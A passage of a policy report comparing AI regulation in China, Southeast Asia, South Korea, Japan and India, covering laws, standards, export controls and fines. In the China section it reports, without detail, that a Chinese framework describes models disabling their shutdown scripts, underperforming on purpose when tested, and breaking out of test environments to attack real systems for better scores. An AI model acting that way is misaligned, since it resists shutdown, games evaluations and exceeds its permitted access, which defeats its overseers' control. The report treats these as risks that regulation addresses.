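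Chinese rules protect users from addiction, fraud, impersonation and misuse of personal data, and courts have added to these protections. The Beijing Internet Court held that a companion app had infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission. It also ruled that the facial information used in face-swapping apps is protected personal information. In another case, which the Supreme People's Court published as a model for other judges, an unauthorised AI clone of someone's voice infringed that person's rights. These protections are against companies and other individuals, and users have much less protection against the state, which is Wang's main complaint.

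### Loss of control, hacking and biological weapons

The main Chinese document on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in 2024 and has updated every September since. Version 2.0 added the principle of preventing loss of control. China Daily quoted a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory who called the change a "major leap" because the goal was now to keep the technology under human control as well as to prevent particular harms.

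TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, goes into much more detail. It describes models that changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last example apparently refers to incidents like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer. The preface raises the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. Most of these concerns would be familiar to safety researchers in London or San Francisco.

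The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, told the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is a guidance document, but that regulators can measure companies against it. It can also preview binding rules, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested when version 2.0 appeared. That version listed emotional dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025. The CAC published its draft rule on AI companions three months later, and the final rule took effect in July 2026. If officials treat loss of control the same way, a binding rule could come quickly, but they have not announced one.

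Chinese institutions have disagreed about how urgent these risks are. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. China's official arms control white paper discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address AI-assisted biological or cyber misuse. By September 2026, however, *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator was flagging both loss of control and biological risks.

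Technical standards for these dangers are still at an early stage. TC260 has created a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents that identifies eleven threats and proposes eight new standards. A state-backed testing institution has expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. But an official at the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Without such tests, a regulator would struggle to enforce a duty to keep models safe.

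The ethics rule comes closest to a binding duty on severe risks, because an outside review could examine whether people can control a highly autonomous system. The strictness of these reviews will depend on supporting standards that two state institutes have only announced plans to write.

### What companies have promised

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a government research academy, published a set of voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed them, according to China Daily. The companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The new text emphasized frontier risks slightly more. DeepSeek, then the country's best-known developer, did not sign it.

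AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed a similar international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it. Companies elsewhere also complied unevenly, so this is weak evidence that the problem is specific to China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did more than most companies, publishing a plan for managing frontier risks along with the results of its own tests.

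Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, took more concrete steps in 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which had helped to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and limited the model's most sensitive hacking features to vetted partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In October, Moonshot AI removed data related to hacking from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want its open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

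Z.ai's approach only delays misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company admitted it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. TC260's framework also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Moonshot's approach may protect its model for longer, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned, but Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which are also useful for hacking. No Chinese rule required either company to take these measures.

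### The draft export controls

In mid-October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restrict exports of AI tools that search for software vulnerabilities. If it passes, China will have a binding rule on dangerous AI capabilities, but the rule won't stop developers from building the same tools within China.

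A social media account affiliated with CCTV explained that, under the draft, people abroad could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company that wanted to transfer a restricted model or run it on foreign servers would be subject to the controls. The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

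In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke took the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants to be able to stop the outflow of models but doesn't want to stop it yet. Safety is probably only part of the motive. Open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and the power to withhold them would give the government leverage. TC260's framework, published a month earlier, lists other countries' export controls on AI among supply chain risks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may eventually sort open models into grades and treat the riskier ones more strictly.

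### The missing general law

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law. She also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. China still had no national law dedicated to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported her remarks.

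China has repeatedly promised AI legislation. Its legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, the justice minister said in March 2026 that research on AI legislation would speed up, and the government's plan in May called for comprehensive legislation. None of these produced an official draft or a timetable.

Legal scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law, which have no legal force but show the options under discussion. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. A draft from the China University of Political Science and Law also sorts AI by risk, with closer supervision of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. Either draft would make China's regulation more like the EU's.

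Scholars at Nanjing University published a shorter proposal in April 2026, a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later regulations. It would ban some uses, such as manipulating minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and set stricter requirements for AI in courts, hiring, finance and health care. It would also give rights to people affected by AI decisions and limit the state's own use of AI, which the existing rules barely do. Zhejiang University scholars released another draft in October.

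Two articles in state media argued in April that the conditions for a national AI law were "not ripe", because a statute would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. The Nanjing proposal partly answers this objection, since ministries could update the detailed rules without changing the law. But it would leave the ministries to decide how strict the law is in practice.

### Strict rules or development first?

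Singer and Sheehan think Chinese AI companies may face the heaviest compliance burden in the world. But they add that regulators have spent the past three years simplifying compliance to avoid damaging China's competitiveness. TC260's framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" in the same paragraph that commits China to keeping AI safe.

Enforcement supports the view that the rules on public services are strict. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against companies that skipped the filing, had poor security reviews or training data, left out labels or spread false information. Two months later it opened a platform where the public can report violations. The market regulator has acted against businesses that trade on the names of well-known AI products or exaggerate what their AI can do. Courts have also held companies responsible for what their users make.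 In a case about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, a Hangzhou court ruled that an AI platform can be liable for copyright infringement if it profits from infringing images and fails to take reasonable precautions.

The case for "development first" is based on what the government has chosen not to require. It softened the companion rule where compliance would have been hardest for companies, exempted research from the generative AI rule and addressed the most serious risks only in voluntary documents. Similarly, the CAC's April campaign mainly targeted missing paperwork and bad content rather than models that could carry out cyberattacks or evade human control.

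The number of registered services fits either view. More than a thousand services and applications had completed one of the two filings by the end of 2025, so the procedure has not stopped the industry from growing. But the total does not count any companies that gave up, or measure how much companies changed their models to pass.

China and the EU are strict about different things. A Chinese company must register a chatbot before the public can use it, but it has no specific legal duty to find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon. The EU places that duty on developers of the most advanced models.

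## How do Southeast Asian governments regulate AI?

Most Southeast Asian governments regulate AI through voluntary guidelines and existing laws on areas such as personal data and banking. Vietnam is the exception, with a binding AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026. Thailand and Malaysia are preparing AI laws, and Indonesia has drafted two presidential regulations.

### ASEAN's guides and its digital treaty

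The final ASEAN Guide of February 2024 is voluntary, like the draft that Reuters described. It mainly advises companies to make someone in the firm responsible for AI, assess the risks of each system, decide how closely people need to supervise it, monitor it after launch and tell customers how the firm uses it. The guide also recommends that governments train workers, invest in research and start-ups, and promote tools that help businesses follow the advice. A supplement on generative AI from early 2025 covers problems such as false answers, deepfakes and copyright. It recommends independent testing, incident reports and technical marks that show where content came from.

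Neither guide carries penalties, but some governments have used them. Brunei had no AI strategy before 2024, and the national guide it released in 2025 cited ASEAN's as a key source, according to FULCRUM's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, an overview from Singapore's ISEAS institute. Other members lack the money or staff to apply much of the advice. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) attributes uneven adoption to these shortages and proposes a binding regional agreement on AI. ASEAN's next step, a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, was also non-binding.

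ASEAN members can agree on binding rules when they want to. On 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiation, they signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, the group's first standalone treaty on the digital economy. It will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce when it takes effect in May 2027. The treaty contains common rules on AI, data flows, payments and cybersecurity, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026).

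AI probably has a small place in the treaty. *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, a summary published by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia before the signing, lists AI among several "emerging areas", along with financial technology and the protection of source code. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, suggested digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as the first projects. Members can start projects when they are ready and let others join later, so even a binding treaty will not impose one timetable.

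The agreement may affect AI more through its other provisions. Easier data transfers would help companies train and run AI systems across borders. Source code clauses in trade agreements usually limit when a government can demand to see a company's code, which could make it harder for regulators to inspect AI systems.

### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam drafted and passed its AI law in under four months. The government assigned the law to the Ministry of Science and Technology in late August 2025, the ministry published a draft a month later, and the National Assembly passed Law 134/2025 on 10 December. The law covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations that develop, supply or use AI in Vietnam. It exempts AI used solely for defence, security and cryptography, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

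The law sorts AI systems into three classes. A high-risk system could do significant harm to people's lives, health or legal rights, or to the interests of the state. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk.

The law bans some acts regardless of class. Nobody may use AI to exploit children, elderly people or people with disabilities in order to harm them. Nor may anyone use it to systematically deceive people with simulated persons or events if this causes serious harm. The law also bans fake content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. In a one-party state that controls the media, officials could interpret this ban broadly.

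In Vietnam, the provider (the organisation that offers a system under its own name) decides which class the system belongs to. If the class is medium or high, the provider must prepare a file on the system and notify the ministry before launch. Government Decree 142/2026 has supplied many of the details since 1 May. Under the decree, the provider only has to declare the class, and an online portal automatically issues an identification code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). A company that offers a public chatbot in China must do much more, including a security assessment with thousands of test questions.

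The decree keeps many ordinary products, including some office tools, internal systems and games, out of the higher classes. Providers generally don't have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. The portal was late and had still not opened by early June, five weeks after the decree took effect. The government had announced no other formal way to submit a notification.

### Which systems are high-risk in Vietnam?

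For the first five and a half months, companies had no official list of high-risk systems. The prime minister's list took effect on 15 August 2026 and has 46 entries. Of these, 31 concern transport, such as autonomous driving and air traffic management. The rest cover education, health care, banking, the courts, and ethnic and religious affairs (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026).

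Many of the entries are narrow. An AI system that scores borrowers is high-risk if it grants credit or pays out loans without independent approval by a credit officer. A bank can therefore avoid the high-risk class by having an officer approve each loan. This protects customers only if the officer examines the application and is willing to override the software. Recruitment software, which is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, does not appear among the six sectors.

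Providers of high-risk systems have duties much like those in the EU, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Their systems also need a conformity assessment before launch. An outside body must assess some of the listed systems, while providers can assess the others themselves.

Vietnam's law also has a rule on compensation, which the EU's AI Act lacks. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the regulations, the organisation using it must normally compensate the victim, and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. For example, a hospital would normally have to compensate a patient injured by a surgical robot, so it would have good reason to question the manufacturer closely before buying one.

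Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and those whose systems require outside certification also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Decree 142 did not explain how these requirements apply to services delivered over the internet from abroad. A foreign company that ignores the rules may be hard to reach, but Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, points out that the regulator can still hold a Vietnamese bank or hospital responsible for checking the system it uses.

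### Deadlines, incidents and fines

The law took effect on schedule, although a technology trade association had asked for an 18-month moratorium. Systems already in use have 12 months to comply, until 1 March 2027, or 18 months, until 1 September 2027, if they are in health care, education or finance. They can keep running during that period unless the authorities find that they could cause serious harm. The list of high-risk systems sets the same two deadlines for systems that were already operating when the list took effect.

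Vietnam is stricter than the EU on older systems, most of which the EU exempts unless their design changes significantly. Vietnam's deadlines also come earlier. The EU's requirements for uses such as lending and education start in December 2027, three months after Vietnam's last transition period ends.

Vietnam requires companies to report serious incidents, whatever the system's risk class. The decree allows 72 hours for a first report on an urgent incident and five working days for others, with a fuller report due within 15 days. The draft set tighter deadlines, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that pose a risk of significant harm to cybersecurity, and the law covers research and development as well as finished products. An attack by a model during a test,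 like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, might therefore count as a serious incident if it happened in Vietnam. It is harder to say whether it would count in the EU, because of the EU's exemption for testing.

Vietnam's AI law leaves the government to set fines. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) describes a decree on the digital technology industry, in force from 22 December 2026, with fines of up to 200 million dong (less than $10,000). The decree may not apply to breaches of the AI law. If fines for those breaches are similar, large foreign companies will hardly notice them. They would have more to fear from the authorities' power to suspend or recall a system.

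### What Vietnam dropped from its draft

The September 2025 draft was closer to the EU's AI Act. It had a fourth class for "unacceptable" systems, duties for developers of general-purpose models, and extra duties, such as adversarial testing, for models that posed systemic risk, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In severe cases, fines could have reached 2 percent of a company's previous year's revenue, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*.

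The final law contains none of these provisions. It drops the "unacceptable" class but moves most of the banned uses to a separate article. The draft would also have banned real-time biometric identification in public places without safeguards, but the final list of prohibited acts does not mention it.

The changes for general-purpose models matter more. The final text mentions these models only as a technology that the state should help develop. A company can release a very capable model in Vietnam without a specific duty to test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Few companies in Vietnam are likely to train such a model soon, so lawmakers may have seen little benefit in imposing that duty. But foreign models are already available there, and Vietnam now relies on other governments and the developers to check them.

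The law also serves as industrial policy. Ten of its 35 articles deal with infrastructure, domestic technology, training and support for companies. They provide for a national AI development fund, state investment in computing power and language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. Start-ups can receive vouchers for computing and help with the cost of conformity assessments. The prime minister can list important AI applications in essential sectors that must run on national infrastructure, which lets the government limit dependence on foreign suppliers.

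### Drafts in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines

Thailand started earlier than Vietnam but has moved more slowly. It began drafting an AI law in 2023, using the EU's AI Act as a template, then made little progress for two years. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, the government body drafting the law, later said the text needed changes to suit local circumstances. FULCRUM reported that the agency held a public consultation in 2025 and was still revising the draft in early 2026, with no clear date for a law.

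The Thai draft would let sector regulators decide which uses of AI are high-risk. The argument is that a health or financial regulator knows its own field and is less likely to burden harmless products by mistake. Britain divides the work similarly, though it has no AI statute. The approach is weaker in fields such as recruitment, where no single regulator may feel responsible.

Malaysia has relied on voluntary guidelines so far. Its digital minister told Parliament on 5 October 2026 that an AI Governance Bill would follow early in 2027. The minister described it as a framework for all sectors that would complement each sector's existing laws. This description doesn't show how strict the bill will be, because a framework can contain strict duties or little more than principles.

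In 2024, Indonesia was planning a comprehensive AI law, but it has since scaled back to two presidential regulations, one containing an AI roadmap and the other on AI ethics. The government expected the president to sign them in early 2026, but they were still unsigned in September. FULCRUM describes the plan as a "soft" law or framework that, like Thailand's draft, lets each sector decide what is high-risk. Meanwhile, Indonesia's banking regulator has issued its own AI guidance.

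Lawmakers in the Philippines have proposed AI bills, and the country is moving towards binding rules. But its efforts "remain scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates", according to *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan, 2026). A Filipino who loses a job or a loan because of an AI system may therefore struggle to find out which agency is responsible.

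The table shows how far each country had got by late 2026, or at the latest date for which its position is known.

| Country | Main instrument | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law | In force since March 2026; deadlines for existing systems in 2027 |
| Thailand | Draft AI law | Under revision, no date set |
| Malaysia | AI Governance Bill | Due in Parliament in early 2027 |
| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations | Unsigned in September 2026 |
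| Philippines | Several bills | Under discussion |
| Singapore | Guidelines and existing laws | In use |
| Brunei | National AI guide | Voluntary, released in 2025 |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | National AI strategies | In preparation in early 2026 |
| Timor-Leste | Digital strategy that does not mention AI | No separate AI plan in early 2026 |

### How Singapore supervises AI in banks

Singapore has no general AI law and has not announced one. It publishes guidelines, such as its Model AI Governance Framework, and offers companies a testing toolkit called AI Verify. Existing laws on personal data, consumer protection and individual industries still apply to companies that use AI.

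Guidelines can have considerable force, as they do in banking. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks, examined how several banks used AI and then published good practices for the whole industry. A bank that follows them identifies where it uses AI, tests each system before and after it goes live, keeps records that MAS can inspect, and asks its suppliers to warn it when they change a model.

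Under the MAS guidance, a Singapore bank that buys a lending model from a California company, for example, should check that the model works for borrowers in Singapore. Even if the supplier tested it thoroughly, it probably did so on American customers. Kashyap considers local testing especially important in Southeast Asia, because good results on English-language data do not show that a model can read medical notes in Thai or loan files in Indonesian.

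MAS cannot fine a bank merely for departing from the good practices, but it can compare the bank's conduct with them during an inspection, rate the bank as riskier and examine it more closely, which most banks will want to avoid. The same approach would work less well for an online shop or a recruitment agency, which has no supervisor with comparable powers, so Singapore's customers are better protected in some industries than in others.

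### Did Southeast Asia copy the EU?

Vietnam's AI law borrows from the EU's AI Act. It defines an AI system in almost the same way, and both laws use risk classes and conformity assessments. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from the Act. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* finds that it "closely mirrors" the European model, though with more emphasis on digital sovereignty.

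Han-Wei Liu, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reaches a different conclusion in the study *Global Norms, Diverse Paths*. Liu compared Vietnam's statute, Thailand's draft, Malaysia's proposed framework and Singapore's mix of guidelines and existing law, using the EU's AI Act as a reference point but not as a measure of quality. Legal Theory Blog posted the study's summary in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026).

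The four countries agree on principles, which also match those of the OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly. They differ sharply in what their rules cover, how they classify risks, which institutions are in charge and who is liable for damage. They also differ in how they treat regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product under supervision, sometimes with lighter rules. None reproduces the EU's system. Liu therefore calls the process "selective adaptation", in which each country combines shared concepts to suit its own legal tradition, institutions and development plans.

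The history of Vietnam's law supports this view. Drafts of the law included versions of the European provisions on general-purpose models and revenue-based fines, but the final law left them out. Thailand's agency also started from the European text, then decided it did not suit the country. These look like choices, although pressure from companies or foreign governments could have influenced them.

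Liu's evidence is a weaker guide to the eventual law in Thailand and Malaysia than in Vietnam, because both countries could still change their plans. The study also leaves out Indonesia, the region's most populous country. Liu argues only against strong versions of the Brussels effect, and a milder version still holds. Vietnam took much of its law's vocabulary and structure from the EU, though it chose its own list of high-risk systems and dropped the most expensive penalties.

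Liu also finds that a dedicated AI law is not a reliable sign that a government can control AI risks. Singapore may manage them credibly without one because it has detailed laws for many sectors and regulators with technical skills. Vietnam, by contrast, had a law before it had a list of high-risk systems or a working portal.

Liu expects interoperability to be the next difficulty, since a company that sells AI across the region will face increasingly different national systems. ASEAN members are also aligning with different outside powers on AI and supply chains, so one government may call a system trustworthy because it passed tests for transparency and human oversight, while another judges it by its country of origin. Shared testing standards would do little to resolve that disagreement.

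### Was "hands-off" an accurate description?

The 2023 Reuters description remains accurate for ASEAN itself, because the ASEAN Guide and its supplement are still voluntary. It was a poor forecast for the region's governments, since Vietnamese law now imposes duties, requires assessments and allows AI systems to be taken out of service. In September 2025, three months before Vietnam passed its law, the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American think tank, still called the region's approach "innovation-friendly" and urged governments to consider more binding rules.

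Not all of Southeast Asia has turned to strict regulation. Tupaz and colleagues describe the region's governments as "racing" to adopt binding rules, but only Vietnam has finished. Thailand has been drafting its rules for about three years, and Indonesia's regulations have missed their expected date. Singapore, which has the most experience of AI policy in the region, has chosen not to join them.

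"Hands-off" also covers both governments that hold back on purpose and governments that cannot do much. Singapore decided against a general AI law but supervises banks closely. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no personal data protection law in force in early 2026, according to FULCRUM, and their enforcement of cybersecurity rules was weak.

Southeast Asian governments are regulating the use of AI in lending, transport and health care, but they are largely leaving severe risks from frontier models to the countries where companies develop them. Vietnam dropped its planned duties for general-purpose models, and Singapore's guidelines are voluntary.

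### Why did governments choose differently?

Administrative capacity explains some of the differences. An AI regulator needs people who can read technical files and question a company's tests. Singapore has them, and FULCRUM names Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as the members best placed to give data protection authorities a role in enforcing AI rules. Timor-Leste, where about 34 percent of the population used the internet in 2023, has more basic problems to solve first. But capacity does not predict which countries will pass a law, because if it did, Singapore would probably have acted before Vietnam.

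Industrial policy better explains Vietnam's AI law. The government treats AI as a national priority technology, and the law let it create a development fund and a system of state support alongside rules on risk. Liu finds a similar mix in Thailand's and Malaysia's plans. Singapore also spends public money on AI, but through strategies and funding programmes that don't require an AI statute. Vietnam has the strictest AI law in Southeast Asia and is also using it to build up its industry, which weakens the common assumption that a government must choose between promoting AI and regulating it.

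Legal and political traditions also matter, though the evidence is thinner. More than a dozen articles of Vietnam's AI law leave details to the government, so the National Assembly could pass it before officials had settled the difficult questions. A one-party legislature can also act faster than one in which rival parties have to agree. Singapore inherited the common law from Britain and, like Britain, has relied on existing regulators. But Malaysia, also a common-law country, is preparing an AI bill, so the common law does not by itself keep a government from legislating.

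## Where do Japan, South Korea and India fit?

South Korea has a binding AI law, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's AI law has no penalties, though the government plans to add some for companies that offer the most capable systems. India has decided against a general AI law, but it has binding rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content.

In 2023 the Asian democracies of Japan, South Korea and India seemed to be in much the same position. Reuters reported that many of the Asian governments the EU was trying to win over preferred to wait and see.

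### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. A decree with the details came into force at the same time, according to Yoo's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (2026). The Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on it, including foreign ones (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026). The Act's full title mentions both the development of AI and the "establishment of trust", the government's two stated reasons for the law.

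The duties apply only to high-impact AI, generative AI and high-performance AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and lending. The category is close to what the EU calls high-risk.

A company that sells software for deciding loan applications, for example, must first work out whether its product is high-impact. It can do this itself or ask the government, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. If the product is high-impact, the company must manage the risks, keep records, make sure people can oversee the software, and explain its results as far as is technically possible. Under the Act, the company should also try to assess the effect on people's basic rights, but this is not compulsory.

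Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it in advance and label what it produces. If the output is a realistic fake, the label must be easy to recognise.

Developers of high-performance AI, meaning frontier models, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and be ready to respond to safety incidents. According to AlgeriaTech, these duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. California uses nearly the same threshold. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a frontier model used for lending could fall under both sets of duties.

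South Korean officials called the frontier duties a world first. That is true only among countries, because the EU and California already had such duties.

Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in South Korea whom the authorities can contact. For example, a company with a million daily users in the country needs one even if it has no office there.

### Fines and the grace period

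South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, as Park (2026) reported when the law took effect. The EU can fine a large company hundreds of times as much for breaking comparable rules. A fine as small as South Korea's would not worry OpenAI or Google, though it might worry a South Korean start-up.

Even these fines do not apply yet. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year, during which officials would help companies comply. A month later, the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). This refusal made less difference than it seemed to, because the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to official documents quoted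 in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

AlgeriaTech objects that only the fines are on hold, and that the ministry can still order corrections or suspend a dangerous service. But the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations, and without those the ministry will probably learn of a breach only when a company admits it or someone complains.

The first year of the grace period ends in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, the main employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period, arguing that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remained unsettled. Kim (2026) reports in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* that small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements for a similar reason.

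The law is still changing. Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Lee (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a government study group moved on to drafting further amendments in September, and is also looking at AI agents and at AI in robots and other machines.

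### What South Korea took from the EU

South Korea took the basic structure of its AI law from the EU's. Both laws set stricter duties for sensitive uses, require labels on synthetic content, use computing power to identify frontier models, and apply to foreign companies.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves out the EU's list of banned practices. It does not prohibit social scoring or emotion recognition at work, for example, although other South Korean laws may limit them. It also leaves out fines based on turnover and the EU's paperwork for general-purpose models below the frontier. Instead, it contains a great deal of industrial policy. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, describes the law as combining industrial promotion with "baseline obligations".

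Reuters described South Korea's approach as relaxed in 2023, but the country has since moved further towards binding law than Japan or India. The effect on companies will depend on what the government does in January.

### Japan's AI promotion law

Japan passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, and all of it had taken effect by 1 September. According to the OECD, the government worried that Japan was slow to develop and use AI and that the public was uneasy about the risks. Officials hoped that people would use AI more if they trusted it, so they presented promotion and safety as parts of one policy.

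A government panel set the limits of Japan's AI law before it was drafted, concluding in December 2024 that legal restrictions should apply only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily (Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024)). Yutaka Matsuo, who had criticised the EU's rules in 2023, chaired the panel's parent council.

The law therefore relies on cooperation. Under Article 16, the government can collect information, study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. It cannot fine a company that ignores the advice, but it can publish the company's name, as Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains. This may matter to a company that depends on Japanese customers or public contracts. Other Japanese laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still carry penalties.

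On 19 December 2025, the government issued guidelines under the law on how companies, researchers, public bodies and citizens should develop and use AI responsibly. The guidelines follow the G7's Hiroshima process, as the AI Strategy Council and its study group had proposed. Four days later, also under the law, the government issued a national plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

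A second plan followed within seven months, on 14 July 2026, mainly because of AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) calls for government departments to adopt agents and for companies to redesign their decision-making around AI. Both plans set out how the government will promote and govern AI, but neither gives companies new legal duties.

### Japan's plan to add penalties

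Japan is preparing to make part of its AI law binding. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and would back the state's new powers with penalties. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report, links the change to a rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks and suggests that the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

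An earlier outline, from 18 November, gave another reason. Some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline did not name them, although publicity is the strongest sanction in the current law.

The new duties would apply to AI capable enough to play a central part in a major cyberattack or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The duties would cover foreign services once they had a certain number of users in Japan. A Japanese company that builds a product on someone else's model would probably have lighter duties, because the drafters think the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

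If a company released a powerful model with poor safeguards, officials would first have to ask it for a report or order it to improve. They could penalize the company only if it refused. California, by contrast, can seek a penalty as soon as a developer breaks its law.

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports proposed fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. If parliament approves those figures, Japan's highest fine will be about thirty times South Korea's. The drafters have not yet said how capable a model must be to fall under the law, so it is hard to tell how many companies it would affect.

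This change is smaller than it looks. The November outline still calls it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and leaves everyday risks to existing laws and guidelines. That same month, another government council began discussing how to relax rules that hinder AI and self-driving cars (News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). The 2024 panel had already accepted legal limits where voluntary action was unlikely to work, and the government now thinks frontier models are such a case. It is still taking a wait-and-see approach to most other AI.

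### India's guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Their seven principles, called "sutras", come from a report by a central bank committee and include "innovation over restraint". The guidelines leave enforcement to existing laws and sector regulators, as JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* explains. A bank that uses AI to approve loans, for instance, still answers to the central bank.

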